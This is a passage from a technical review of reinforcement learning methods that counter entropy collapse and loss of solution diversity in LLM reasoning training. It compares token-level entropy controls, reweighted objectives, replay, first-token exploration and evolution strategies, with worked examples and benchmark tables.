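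FP16 also reduces the mismatch between the program that samples responses and the one that trains on them. In *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025), one BF16 run became unstable after about 150 steps, while the FP16 run continued smoothly.

### Restraining a few influential tokens

Cui and colleagues used the covariance identity to choose which tokens to restrain. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) sets out the selection rules for their two methods, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov. Both begin in the same way:

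1. Average the log-probability and the advantage over all tokens in the batch.
2. For each token, multiply its log-probability minus the first average by its advantage minus the second.

Clip-Cov then randomly picks a small number of tokens whose product lies in a chosen high range and drops them from the update. KL-Cov ranks all tokens by the product and applies a KL penalty to the small share with the highest values. The penalty lets the probabilities of those tokens change, but keeps them closer to their old values.

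The tokens with the highest products are probably rare tokens in failed responses. Suppose the average log-probability is −0.3 and the average advantage is zero. A token with 1% probability in a failed response with an advantage of −0.77 has a product of 3.3, compared with 0.25 for a token with 90% probability in a successful response with an advantage of 1.29. In the run described earlier, the top 0.02% of tokens averaged 5.65, far more than a likely token could reach. KL-Cov may therefore work mainly by keeping training from eliminating rare tokens that appeared in failed responses.

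The next table gives results for Qwen2.5-32B from verl's *Recipe* (2025), a guide to the two methods for users of the training library verl.

| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | Average of seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 21.8% | 16.2% | 84.2% | 45.8% |
| Clip-Higher | 35.6% | 22.3% | 77.2% | 47.2% |
| Clip-Cov | 32.3% | 22.7% | 87.0% | 50.3% |
| KL-Cov | 36.8% | 30.8% | 84.6% | 52.2% |

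The published averages differ slightly from the plain means of the seven scores, but the ranking is the same. Clip-Higher nearly matched KL-Cov on AIME 2024 but lost 7 points on the easier MATH-500. The gains were much smaller for the 7-billion-parameter model, where GRPO averaged 38.6%, Clip-Higher 38.8%, Clip-Cov 40.4% and KL-Cov 40.6%.

Clip-Cov can also fail late in training. When Yu and colleagues used it to train a 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 60.8% at step 3,600 to 0.2% at step 4,000 and never recovered. The model's responses ran to the maximum length, and the share with a final answer in the required format fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. Around the time of the failure, most updates had no variation in reward and no tokens that met Clip-Cov's criterion. Yu and colleagues suggest that a method that acts on so few tokens could do little once nearly all attempts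 failed.

### Changing the weight of successes

Jin and colleagues found that tokens with positive advantages cause most of the collapse, so their method, positive-advantage reweighting, adjusts the weight of these tokens. In one version, the weight starts at 0. At each step, it rises by 0.05 if entropy is at or above a target of 0.2 and falls by 0.05 if entropy is below the target, but it always stays between 0 and 1.

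They compared this with other methods on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training only on mathematics problems. All runs in the table except the second used four updates per batch.

| Method | Final entropy | Mathematics, one attempt | Mathematics, pass@64 | Programming, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% | 12.4% |
| GRPO, one update per batch | 0.118 | 44.1% | 74.4% | 7.9% |
| Clip-Higher | 0.539 | 44.0% | 73.8% | 5.9% |
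| Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 45.0% | 75.8% | 7.9% |
| KL-Cov | 0.197 | 43.5% | 74.4% | 7.6% |
| Positive-advantage reweighting | 0.187 | 45.7% | 73.2% | 6.9% |
| Dropping random positive-advantage tokens | 0.058 | 44.9% | 73.1% | 8.8% |

Every method that raised entropy also raised pass@64, by 2 to 5 points, with little change in single-attempt accuracy. But one update per batch did as well as most of the special methods, and dropping a random selection of positive-advantage tokens was nearly as good as reweighting them. GRPO with four updates per batch was clearly the best at programming, but one update per batch also scored lower, at 7.9%, so the lower programming scores are not specific to the entropy controls.

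On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization (OPEFO), by Xu and colleagues, balances tokens by their predicted effect on entropy. In each batch, it adds up the predicted increases, U, and the predicted decreases, D, and computes

λ = (D − U) / (D + U)

It then multiplies entropy-raising updates by 1 + λ and entropy-lowering ones by 1 − λ. If D is 3 and U is 1, λ is 0.5 and both sides equal 1.5.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 52.4% on six benchmarks when trained with OPEFO and 50.1% with GRPO alone, both using one update per batch. Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, which used eight updates per batch, scored 50.7% and 50.5%. For each method, Xu and colleagues reported the checkpoint with the highest average on these same benchmarks, which tends to inflate all the scores.

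The small size of λ raises doubts about the explanation. It stayed positive and averaged about 0.001 during training, so it changed a typical update by only about a tenth of a percent. With λ fixed at 0.001, accuracy was 49.8%, slightly below GRPO with one update per batch. If the 2.3-point gain is real, it must come from occasional larger corrections.

Other methods give larger advantages to tokens where the model is uncertain. Hao and colleagues found that this can speed up entropy collapse. Updates at uncertain positions change entropy the most, in either direction, so enlarging them while entropy is falling makes it fall faster. Consistent with this, one such method tested by Jin and colleagues ended with an entropy of 0.017, slightly below GRPO's.

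Hao and colleagues' own method, STEER, reduces the weight of tokens with the largest predicted entropy changes. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.61 to 0.72 with the actual changes, compared with 0.04 to 0.08 for the covariance estimate. Clip-Cov and KL-Cov may therefore work for some reason other than accurately predicting entropy changes.

### Targets and schedules

*Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* proposes two controllers that hold entropy near its starting level. REPO lowers the advantage of tokens that are more likely than average and raises that of unlikely ones. It doubles the strength of this adjustment when entropy is below the target and halves it when entropy is above. ADAPO varies Clip-Higher's upper limit between 20% and 32%.

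An exact entropy bonus requires keeping the logits for the whole vocabulary in memory, while REPO needs only the probability of each sampled token. Both controllers scored higher than GRPO and DAPO, the algorithms they modify.

However, the paper's best AppWorld result came from RLOO, a policy gradient method with no entropy control that made one update per batch in these runs. The model trained with it in FP16 completed 79% of the normal test tasks and 71% of the harder ones. Together with the results of Jin and Xu and their colleagues, this makes a single update on fresh samples a strong baseline. It is slow in large systems, though, because sampling has to wait for each update.

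Holding entropy constant may not be ideal either. In *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) schedule entropy much as developers schedule the learning rate. Their method, Entrocraft, compares the current entropy with a target range that can change during training. It drops every rollout with a positive advantage when entropy is below the range, and every rollout with a negative advantage when entropy is above it.

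In the earlier example of eight answers to the prompt about 24, all three successes would thus be discarded when entropy is low, leaving only the five failures for training. The model would learn what to avoid but nothing directly about what worked. Sampling the discarded rollouts still takes time, although the update requires less compute.

Li and colleagues found that a linear decline from a high level to a slightly lower one worked best among the schedules they tried. With Entrocraft, a 4-billion-parameter model outperformed an 8-billion-parameter baseline, and training kept improving results for up to four times as long. Pass@32 on AIME 2025 was 50% higher than the baseline's in relative terms.

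Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective*, also let entropy fall towards the end of training. They control it with clipping limits that are wide for rare tokens and narrow for likely ones. Applying this rule to the upper limit raises entropy, and applying it to the lower limit reduces it. One schedule raises entropy during the first half of training and lowers it during the second. Another lets entropy rise and fall between 20% of its starting value and an upper bound that gradually decreases. Both teams reason that exploration matters most early on, while a finished model should answer reliably.

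### Acting only at decision points

*Beyond the 80/20 Rule* found that only about 20% of tokens in a model's reasoning have high entropy, and that these tend to be points where the reasoning can go in different directions. If a control acts on every token, most of the tokens it acts on are therefore ones where there is little choice about what comes next.

Jang, Lee and Kim (2026), in *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Bunch*, argue that collapse comes from the model growing overconfident too early at a small number of decision points. Their method, SCOPE, scores each token and applies a KL penalty only to about the top 5%. It improved results on mathematics benchmarks, both with rewards from a verifier and with rewards from the model itself.

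A related method, FRACT, gives better evidence that the choice of tokens matters. FRACT, which Hansle Lee, who also worked on SCOPE, lists among their papers, uses a different score to choose which tokens to penalize. It beat KL-Cov by 3 to 5 points on three sizes of Qwen2.5 and added about 1.5% to the computation. In a test on the smallest model, applying the same amount of penalty to random tokens gained only 0.9 points, and deliberately penalizing the wrong tokens scored 0.7 points below GRPO.

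Random selection did better in Jin and colleagues' experiment, but that experiment limited it to tokens with positive advantages. The sign of the advantage may explain part of the benefit of the more elaborate scores.

| Control | What it changes | Main cost | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy bonus | Raises uncertainty at every position | Memory; 4% to 8% more update time in Shen's runs | Entropy can grow without bound |
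| Clip-Higher | Room for rare tokens to rise | Almost none | No target; useless with one update per batch |
| Clip-Cov, KL-Cov | Updates on a few tokens | A simple calculation per token | Clip-Cov failed late in one long run |
| Positive-advantage reweighting | Influence of successes | A target to choose | Learns less from successes when entropy is low |
| OPEFO | Balance of predicted entropy changes | Needs the entropy at each position | Relies on an approximation |
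| REPO, ADAPO | Token advantages or the upper clipping limit | Little extra computation | Hold only the average steady |
| Entrocraft | Which rollouts enter the update | Discarded rollouts | Can drop every success in a group |
| SCOPE | Updates at likely decision points | A score for each token | Depends on finding the right tokens |

### Does more entropy mean more solutions?

The main objection to all these methods is that token entropy measures uncertainty about words. Suppose responses run to 500 tokens with an average entropy of 0.30 nats per token, or 150 nats in total. A choice between two equally likely approaches contributes log 2, or 0.69 nats, which is less than half a percent of the total. If the model stopped using one of the approaches, the average would barely change, and slightly more varied wording would hide the loss completely. ProRL showed that token entropy can even rise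 while the answers become less varied.

In Xu and colleagues' runs, for example, the entropy bonus produced by far the highest entropy late in training, yet the model solved fewer AIME 2024 problems in 32 attempts (50.1%) than after ordinary GRPO (59.8%). It also did worse on the three other benchmarks in that comparison. The exact figures need some caution, because the same model's published pass@16 is lower than its pass@8, which is impossible if both come from the same responses.

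Yu and colleagues found no stable relation between entropy and performance across a range of methods. One of them, GTPO, drove entropy close to zero early in training, but a 7-billion-parameter model trained with it still reached 71.0% on MATH-500. They conclude that the overall level of entropy is an ambiguous diagnostic and a poor target to maximize.

*Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* argues that entropy throughout training matters more than its final value, because a model learns from what it samples along the way. Across the paper's runs, checkpoints with more accumulated entropy tended to be more accurate, especially on AppWorld. The algorithms compared also differed in other ways, so this correlation cannot show that entropy caused the higher accuracy.

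The second, more direct experiment trained Qwen3-8B on either competition mathematics or AppWorld, then on the other task, with three random seeds. Models first trained with GRPO did poorly on the second task, while those first trained with DAPO, and especially REPO, kept exploring and learned more. Preserving entropy can therefore help by keeping a model trainable, even if it does not preserve more ways of solving the first task.

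FRACT supports a different reply, which is that the objection applies to average entropy but not to entropy at the right tokens. On the 7-billion-parameter model, FRACT raised both pass@1 and pass@64 on all four benchmarks, although pass@64 does not measure how many different solutions the model finds to the same problem.

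## Can the objective or the data be changed so that rarer solutions survive?

Entropy controls act on the uncertainty of individual tokens, most of which have little to do with how the model solves a problem. Developers can also act on whole solutions and problems. They can give rare solutions a higher reward, keep the model close to the answers it gave before training, choose which problems and responses it trains on, or replace the policy gradient. These changes are meant to prevent the loss of diversity during training, whereas averaging checkpoints or late layers restores diversity afterward.

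### Paying more for a rare solution

Under GRPO, a correct answer that appears twice in a group gets twice the total push. Sinha and colleagues cancel this effect with inverse probability scaling. The training program divides each reward by the share of the group that gave the same answer, then computes advantages as usual. For the earlier group of eight answers to the prompt about 24, the calculation is:

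| Answer | Rollouts | Total advantage under GRPO | Scaled reward, each | New advantage, each | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 + 19 | 2 | +2.58 | 1 / 0.25 = 4 | +0.71 | +1.41 |
| 7 + 17 | 1 | +1.29 | 1 / 0.125 = 8 | +2.12 | +2.12 |
| Wrong | 5 | −3.87 | 0 | −0.71 | −3.54 |

The common answer used to receive twice the total advantage of the rare one, and now receives two thirds as much. For a policy with one logit per answer, the log-ratio of two equally rewarded answers then changes at the rate

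−(p_A − p_B) × (sum of the rewards of all possible answers)

The minus sign means that the more common answer's lead shrinks. In the worked example with correct route A at 30% and correct route B at 10%, the rate is −0.40, compared with +0.12 under the ordinary policy gradient. Sinha and colleagues prove that the probabilities settle in proportion to the rewards. This is ideal when every answer is either right or wrong, but with graded rewards it can leave too much probability on poor answers. For example, if one excellent answer earns 1 and nine poor ones earn 0.1 each, the excellent one ends up with only 53% of the probability.

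Scaling can also penalize a correct answer. The average scaled reward equals the number of different correct answers in the group. If five of eight rollouts give correct answer A, one gives correct answer B and two fail, A's scaled reward is 1.6, below the average of 2, so the update makes A less likely.

Sinha and colleagues tested the method with a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model on HypoSpace, a set of three puzzles with complete lists of valid answers. They measured the share of valid answers that appeared in the trained model's samples.

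| Puzzle | GRPO | Inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs that fit experimental results | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| Block structures that match a view from above | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Logical expressions that fit observations | 9.5% | 60.7% |

A model also finds more valid answers when it becomes more accurate, so without single-attempt accuracy we can't separate that effect from greater diversity. The gains are large enough that better accuracy probably doesn't explain all of them. The method also needs tuning. It treats any share below a set floor as equal to the floor, so that a single lucky rollout doesn't dominate. On the causal puzzle with groups of eight, the model recovered 42.0% of the answers with a 20% floor and 27.5% with a 10% floor, which has no effect in so small a group. With groups of 32, the 20% floor did worst of the three tested.

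Inverse probability scaling requires a program that can tell solutions apart. If the program compares only final answers and a mathematics problem has one correct answer, every correct solution gets the same scaled reward. GRPO's normalization then cancels the scaling, which leaves ordinary GRPO.

Lochab and colleagues avoid this requirement by using the model's own probabilities. Their method, Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization (UCPO), keeps the total advantage of the successes in a group but divides it unevenly. With n successes, the share of success i is

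(1 − τ)/n + τ × (1/qᵢ) / (sum of 1/q over the successes)

where qᵢ is the model's probability for that response, relative to the other successes, and τ sets the strength. Suppose the model considers the 7 + 17 response half as likely as either 5 + 19 response. With τ = 0.5, its advantage rises from 1.29 to 1.61, and that of each 5 + 19 response falls to 1.13.

Because q is defined over texts rather than solutions, an unusual wording of a familiar solution earns the same bonus as a new solution. Unless an implementation corrects for length, nearly all of the bonus also goes to one long response, because at 0.3 nats per token, 20 extra tokens make a response about 400 times less probable. UCPO also has no effect on a group in which every rollout succeeds, because the advantage to be divided is zero.

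Lochab and colleagues trained three models on 10,000 competition problems and averaged the results over five mathematics benchmarks. They also tested training for pass@k (discussed below).

| Model | Measure | GRPO | UCPO | Training for pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | Pass@1 | 41.8% | 39.7% | 35.1% |
| | Pass@64 | 74.8% | 78.3% | 77.9% |
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen, 7 billion | Pass@1 | 47.4% | 47.6% | 42.7% |
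| | Pass@64 | 79.7% | 83.3% | 79.9% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Pass@1 | 34.1% | 33.9% | 28.8% |
| | Pass@64 | 68.4% | 73.2% | 71.1% |

UCPO raised pass@64 by 3.5 to 4.8 points, with almost no loss in first-attempt accuracy for the two larger models. Its largest reported gain over GRPO on the 7-billion-parameter distilled model, 10 points on AIME 2024, amounts to three problems out of 30. Lochab and colleagues measured variety as the share of mathematical expressions in a correct response that appeared in no other correct response to the same problem. This share averaged 0.215 for UCPO, 0.182 for GRPO, 0.174 for KL-Cov and 0.154 for an entropy bonus. That KL-Cov and the entropy bonus both scored below GRPO gives reason to doubt that more token entropy leads to more solutions.

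### Holding on to the starting model's answers

A KL penalty can compare the policy with its reference model in either direction. The usual form, reverse KL, averages over responses from the policy being trained, while forward KL averages over responses from the reference. *The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026) argues that the choice between them is a neglected cause of diversity collapse.

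Suppose the reference model gives three correct answers 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, and training has shifted the policy to 96%, 3% and 1%. The gradient of each penalty pulls the third answer's logit back up, but with different force:

| Third answer now at | Pull from reverse KL | Pull from forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.035 | 0.19 |
| 0.01% (second answer also at 0.01%) | 0.0008 | 0.20 |

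As an answer becomes rarer in the policy's responses, a reverse KL penalty does less to preserve it, because the penalty is computed on those responses. Forward KL still pushes the policy toward the answer because it is computed on the reference model's responses, which still include it.

At the exact optimum, either penalty leaves equally rewarded answers in their original proportions, so Li and colleagues go too far when they describe reverse KL as a force that drives the policy towards a single solution. The calculation shows instead that reverse KL does little to stop other causes, such as drift or sampling noise, from removing an answer.

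Their method, Diversity-Preserving Hybrid RL (DPH-RL), works in two stages:

1. Before training, the starting model answers each problem several times. Problems that it nearly always solves go into one set and the rest into another. For each problem in the first set, the model gives one more response, which the program stores if it is correct.
2. During training, the unsolved problems get ordinary clipped policy-gradient updates with no KL penalty. The nearly solved problems get no reward-driven updates at all, only a penalty for moving away from the stored responses.

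With forward KL, minimizing this penalty is the same as fine-tuning on the stored responses, so DPH-RL mixes filtered self-distillation into reinforcement learning. A second version uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a more symmetric measure whose penalty levels off as a response's probability approaches zero. Neither version needs to run the reference model during training, so the main extra computation is sampling the responses beforehand.

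Li and colleagues report that DPH-RL beat GRPO on both pass@1 and pass@k in tests on mathematics and database queries, using Llama and Qwen models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. Models trained with reverse KL or no penalty could still solve only about 85% of the problems they had solved before. In another test, the model trained with forward KL used several styles of solution, while the one trained with reverse KL used a single style.

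In theory, forward KL protects every answer that the reference model gives, but in the implementation, one stored response can protect only one approach to its problem. Other approaches survive if they appear in the stored responses to other problems and carry over through the shared parameters. The experiment also does not separate the effect of the choice of divergence from the effect of no longer rewarding success on nearly solved problems, which other work suggests is helpful in itself.

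### Spending updates on unsolved problems

Bayesian Boundary Gating, which Chen and colleagues built on their overtraining argument, weights each problem by the gain in pass@k expected from further training on it. That gain, k(1 − p)^(k − 1), depends on the problem's unknown success rate p. The method starts by treating every value of p as equally likely, updates those probabilities with the results of eight rollouts, and uses the average gain under the updated probabilities as the weight. For k = 256, the weight is 8.73 for a problem with no successes, 0.27 for one with a single success, and below 0.01 for one with two or more.

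The 0.27 is small but far larger than the earlier estimate of less than a trillionth, which assumed p was exactly 1/8. A problem solved once in eight attempts may have a true success rate of 1% or less, in which case further training would still help.

Chen and colleagues used k = 16, which gives weights of 6.0, 2.1, 0.66 and 0.19 to problems with zero, one, two and three successes. Problems with four or more successes fall below the cutoff and don't contribute to the update. They also reduced the reward for successes to 0.3 while leaving the penalty for failures at 1, a technique from Zhu and colleagues known as negative reinforcement. They again trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes.

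| Method | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 64.5% | 96.2% | 7.4% | 53.3% |
| REINFORCE | 75.5% | 92.0% | 10.4% | 50.0% |
| GRPO | 77.5% | 93.0% | 10.8% | 46.7% |
| Bayesian Boundary Gating | 75.6% | 96.6% | 9.9% | 63.3% |

Bayesian Boundary Gating was the only method whose pass@256 matched or exceeded the base model's on all four of the study's benchmarks. Its pass@1 was lower than GRPO's by 1.9 points on MATH-500, 0.9 on AIME and 2.5 on OlympiadBench. The scoring was lenient, counting a response as correct if any answer it marked as final was right.

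Simpler approaches achieve much of the improvement. The next table compares the method with negative reinforcement alone and with two small changes to it.

| Method | OlympiadBench, pass@1 | OlympiadBench, pass@256 | Minerva, pass@1 | Minerva, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 28.5% | 78.5% | 24.4% | 80.9% |
| Negative reinforcement, 20 passes | 38.5% | 73.7% | 38.9% | 77.9% |
| The same, stopped after 5 passes | 36.3% | 77.4% | 36.0% | 79.4% |
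| The same, skipping problems with 6 or more successes in 8 | 37.9% | 77.2% | 35.0% | 80.8% |
| Bayesian Boundary Gating | 37.1% | 78.5% | 37.1% | 81.1% |

Stopping after five passes recovers most of the lost pass@256 on OlympiadBench with a quarter of the training. Bayesian Boundary Gating saves less computation because the model has to attempt a problem eight times before the method can skip it.

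Negative reinforcement alone also helps. Ordinary REINFORCE reached a pass@256 of only 68.7% on OlympiadBench and 72.4% on Minerva, and changing one number recovered about half to two thirds of what it had lost relative to the base model.

Negative reinforcement may preserve diversity by reducing the noise in the updates. A reward of +0.3 for success and −1 for failure is the same as a reward of 1.3 for success with a baseline of 1. As the opening section explained, a baseline leaves the direction of the average step unchanged, but it does change the noise. On a problem that the model always solves, REINFORCE with a reward of +1 still reinforces whichever responses it samples. These updates average zero, but their noise lowers diversity over time. A reward of 0.3 makes each update less than a third as large. If this explanation is right, negative reinforcement should help less with GRPO,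 which makes no update when every rollout succeeds.

Training for pass@k changes the objective to reward a set of k responses if at least one is correct. On a single problem with success rate p, the gradient of this objective is the ordinary gradient multiplied by k(1 − p)^(k − 1). For k = 8, the multiplier is 7.5 at a success rate of 1%, 3.1 at 12.5% and 0.06 at 50%. This gives more weight to problems the model rarely solves, but it doesn't change how the correct answers to one problem share their probability.

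Lochab and colleagues' results fit this analysis. Training for pass@k raised pass@64 by 0.2 to 3.1 points over GRPO, but the variety of expressions barely rose, from 0.182 to 0.187. Pass@1 fell by 4.7 to 6.7 points, the largest drop of any method they compared. This objective is therefore unlikely to give developers more ways of solving the same problem.

### Practising one example of each solution

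A solution that appears once in training may not appear again for hundreds of updates. d'Aliberti and colleagues store it instead. Their method, Re:Max, keeps a buffer for every training prompt. When the verifier recognizes a new solution mode, the program saves that response, and later copies of the same solution leave the buffer unchanged. Alongside the usual update on fresh rollouts, the model trains on the stored responses with the loss

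−(average over stored modes of log π(stored response | prompt) / its length in tokens)

This is the loss used in expert iteration, with one example per mode. If the buffer holds 5 + 19 and 7 + 17, each gets half the training weight, even if the model has produced the first a thousand times and the second once. If the model has never produced 11 + 13, that solution gets no weight. With 16 rollouts per prompt and eight passes, a solution that stayed at 2% would have a 92% chance of entering the buffer, while one that stayed at 0.1% would have the 12% chance calculated earlier.

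Using Qwen2.5-0.5B on the easiest level of ModeBench, d'Aliberti and colleagues compared Re:Max and a version of it built on Dr. GRPO with eight other methods, including UCPO, plain MaxRL, and replay that trains on solutions in proportion to how often the model finds them. Averaged over the five tasks, both versions of Re:Max beat all eight on pass@8 and diversity. Re:Max raised pass@8 by about 36 points (90%) over Dr. GRPO and had 1.9 times as many effective modes. Other methods did well on particular tasks. GAPO, for example, reached 2.9 times its baseline's effective modes on PantryPlan but was not consistently better on the other tasks.

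The comparison favours replay in two ways. The half-billion-parameter model collapsed almost completely under ordinary training, so it had the most room to improve. Replay also adds an update on up to 16 stored answers each time a prompt comes up, which needs no extra sampling but trains the model more on correct answers than the methods without replay do. Training equally on each mode seems mainly to increase variety. In graph colouring, it produced about 0.6 more colourings per problem than training on modes in proportion to their frequency, while average accuracy over the five tasks was no different.

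Replay also helped models with one and three billion parameters, and it helped the smallest model on harder problems. At the second difficulty level of graph colouring, the effective number of modes rose from 1.04 to 1.55 with Dr. GRPO. These gains were on unseen problems, but the solutions were still far from evenly spread over the valid colourings.

For the smallest model, d'Aliberti and colleagues also tried KL penalties of different strengths. On average over three tasks, a penalty strong enough to match replay's diversity reduced accuracy. But on the Python and PantryPlan tasks, the penalty did better than replay, because the starting model's outputs were already more varied than those the buffers collected.

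It is less clear how well the method would work with long reasoning. A ModeBench answer is short, so a stored copy contains little besides the solution. A stored mathematical proof would also preserve any clumsy steps that an early version of the model wrote, and the model would keep training on them.

### Starting the rollouts differently

Scaling and replay cannot help correct solutions that never appear in the samples, but developers can change what the model samples. Besides using the diverse self-training data discussed earlier, they can fine-tune the model on varied solutions from several other models before reinforcement learning, as *PRISM* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes. They can also vary the beginning of each rollout, which takes less compute.

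*Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (Kim and No, 2026) found that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct began its answers to school word problems with its most likely first token 65% of the time on average. The twentieth most likely token had a probability of about 0.001%. Yet when the model was forced to begin with that token, it solved 85.4% of the problems, compared with 87.7% when it began with the most likely one. The first token is usually an empty opener such as "First" or "Let", but different openers led to solutions that differed more in meaning.

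REFT picks four first tokens at random from the model's top 20, generates an equal number of rollouts from each, and leaves the rest of training unchanged. Raising the temperature would be a poor substitute. Even at T = 2, a group of eight rollouts would include the twentieth-ranked first token only 1.4% of the time, and the higher temperature would also add randomness to every later token.

On school word problems, a 3-billion-parameter model trained with REFT reached a pass@1 of 86.3%, compared with 84.5% under GRPO, and a pass@64 of 99.4%, compared with 98.6%. Kim and No also tried six alternatives, including higher temperatures and branching at uncertain positions, and all of them improved pass@1 but fell slightly below GRPO on pass@64. Choosing the second token at random, or the most uncertain of the first 64, worked less well than choosing the first at random. REFT took about as long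 as GRPO to generate rollouts, while the three previously published methods took 1.3 to 4.8 times as long.

Removing the first token from the loss tested whether REFT's gain came only from no longer reinforcing the most common first token. GRPO's score barely changed, at 84.6%, while REFT still reached 85.8%. The model therefore learned mainly from the continuations that followed unusual first tokens.

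The gains on harder problems look larger but rest on few cases. For the 7-billion-parameter model, average pass@1 on four benchmarks rose from 37.6% to 43.8%. Three of these benchmarks have only 30 or 40 problems each, and the scores are consistent with sampling one response per problem. If so, the model solved eight more problems across those three benchmarks and eight more of the 500 in MATH-500. Scores also rose in programming and across models from half a billion to 14 billion parameters, which is stronger evidence for the effect than any single score.

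REFT follows naturally from Zhou and Li's finding that alternatives disappear mostly at the start of a response. But Kim and No did not count solution modes after training, so the model may have reached a higher pass@64 by solving more problems, each in only one way.

### Changing the optimizer

Evolution strategies dispense with the policy gradient. In each round, the training program makes a population of N copies of the model, adds random noise ε to the parameters θ of each copy, and measures the copies' rewards on the task. It then moves the original model towards the noise that worked well:

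new θ = θ + α × (average over the copies of normalized reward × ε)

where α is the learning rate. The method needs no backpropagation, the calculation that traces an error back through the network, but every round requires testing the whole population. Earlier work on language models used 30 copies.

Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Best Guess*, compared evolution strategies with reinforcement learning on Qwen models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. On school word problems, reinforcement learning was usually slightly better with one attempt, the two methods were equal at about two attempts, and evolution strategies did better with more. The base model never overtook the model trained with evolution strategies at any size or number of attempts tested.

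Researchers counted the problems that each method gained and lost relative to the base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The reinforcement learning model was OatZero, a public checkpoint.

| Benchmark | Gained, evolution strategies | Lost, evolution strategies | Gained, OatZero | Lost, OatZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 17 |
| OlympiadBench | 56 | 15 | 33 | 49 |
| Minerva | 22 | 6 | 16 | 40 |

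The improvement, with 84 gains against 24 losses, is not plausibly due to luck. The gains are also evidence that evolution strategies do not keep old solutions only by learning little. On more than a quarter of the problems that OatZero lost, its answers had almost no entropy. It gave practically the same wrong answer every time, so extra attempts cannot help. Evolution strategies also did better when a majority vote chose the final answer.

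Cognizant AI Lab, the company behind the research, is a little more cautious in its September post *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026), which describes the results for some pairs of model and benchmark as competitive rather than clear wins.

The objective in evolution strategies doesn't guarantee variety, although Hayes and colleagues say the method preserves it by construction because it looks for parameters that still work when perturbed. The objective is still an expected reward, which is the same whether the model repeats one correct answer or gives several. With very small perturbations, the average update even follows the policy gradient, including its bias toward the more common answer. Any protection must come from larger perturbations or from the path that training takes.

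The difference may also come from how the models were trained and for how long, rather than from the method itself. Other teams trained OatZero and the larger reinforcement learning models and made their own training choices, and reinforcement learning usually had the higher pass@1. Since pass@k tends to fall late in RLVR, it would be fairer to compare the evolution strategies model with an earlier reinforcement learning checkpoint that has the same pass@1.

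### How the remedies compare

The next table shows each method's results relative to GRPO or a close variant. Evolution strategies were also compared with public checkpoints. The studies used different models and tests, so the methods can't be ranked by the size of their gains.

| Remedy | One attempt | Many attempts | Variety of correct solutions | Extra cost | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
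| Inverse probability scaling | Not reported | Not reported | 2.7 to 6.4 times as many valid answers found | Negligible | 4 billion |
| UCPO | −2.0 to +0.2 points | Pass@64 up 3.5 to 4.8 points | Varied expressions up 18% | Almost none | 7 billion |
| DPH-RL | Higher | Higher | More styles in one test | Sampling before training | 32 billion |
| Bayesian Boundary Gating | −0.9 to −2.5 points | Pass@256 up 3.6 and 16.6 points on two benchmarks | Not measured | Rollouts for skipped problems | 7 billion |
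| Negative reinforcement | About 1 point lower | Pass@256 up 1.4 and 6.6 points on the same two | Not measured | None | 7 billion |
| Training for pass@k | −4.7 to −6.7 points | Pass@64 up 0.2 to 3.1 points | Varied expressions up 3% | Not reported | 7 billion |
| Re:Max | Higher | Pass@8 up 36 points (smallest model) | 1.9 times the effective modes (smallest model) | An update on stored answers | 3 billion |
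| REFT | Higher | Pass@64 up 2.6 to 4.0 points on harder mathematics | Not measured after training | Almost none | 14 billion |
| Evolution strategies | Usually slightly lower | Higher from about two attempts | Not measured | Testing a population each round | 32 billion |

Only inverse probability scaling and Re:Max need a verifier that can tell solutions apart. They have the most direct evidence of preserving different solutions, but only on tasks where such a verifier exists and with models of at most 4 billion parameters. The diversity that survives depends on how the developer defines a solution. In the grid experiment with two end points, the agent trained with inverse probability scaling kept reaching both but settled on a few of the paths to each.

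Inverse probability scaling, UCPO and Re:Max can protect a correct solution only after it has appeared in a rollout, and DPH-RL protects only responses sampled from the starting model. REFT explores more widely by making the model use openings that it would almost never choose. Training on failures can also help solutions that have not yet appeared, because lowering the probability of wrong answers raises the probability of other answers. However, it does not steer the model towards the correct ones.

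Some of these methods could offset the limits of others. For example, REFT could find solutions for Re:Max to store, and DPH-RL could protect the nearly solved problems that Bayesian Boundary Gating skips.
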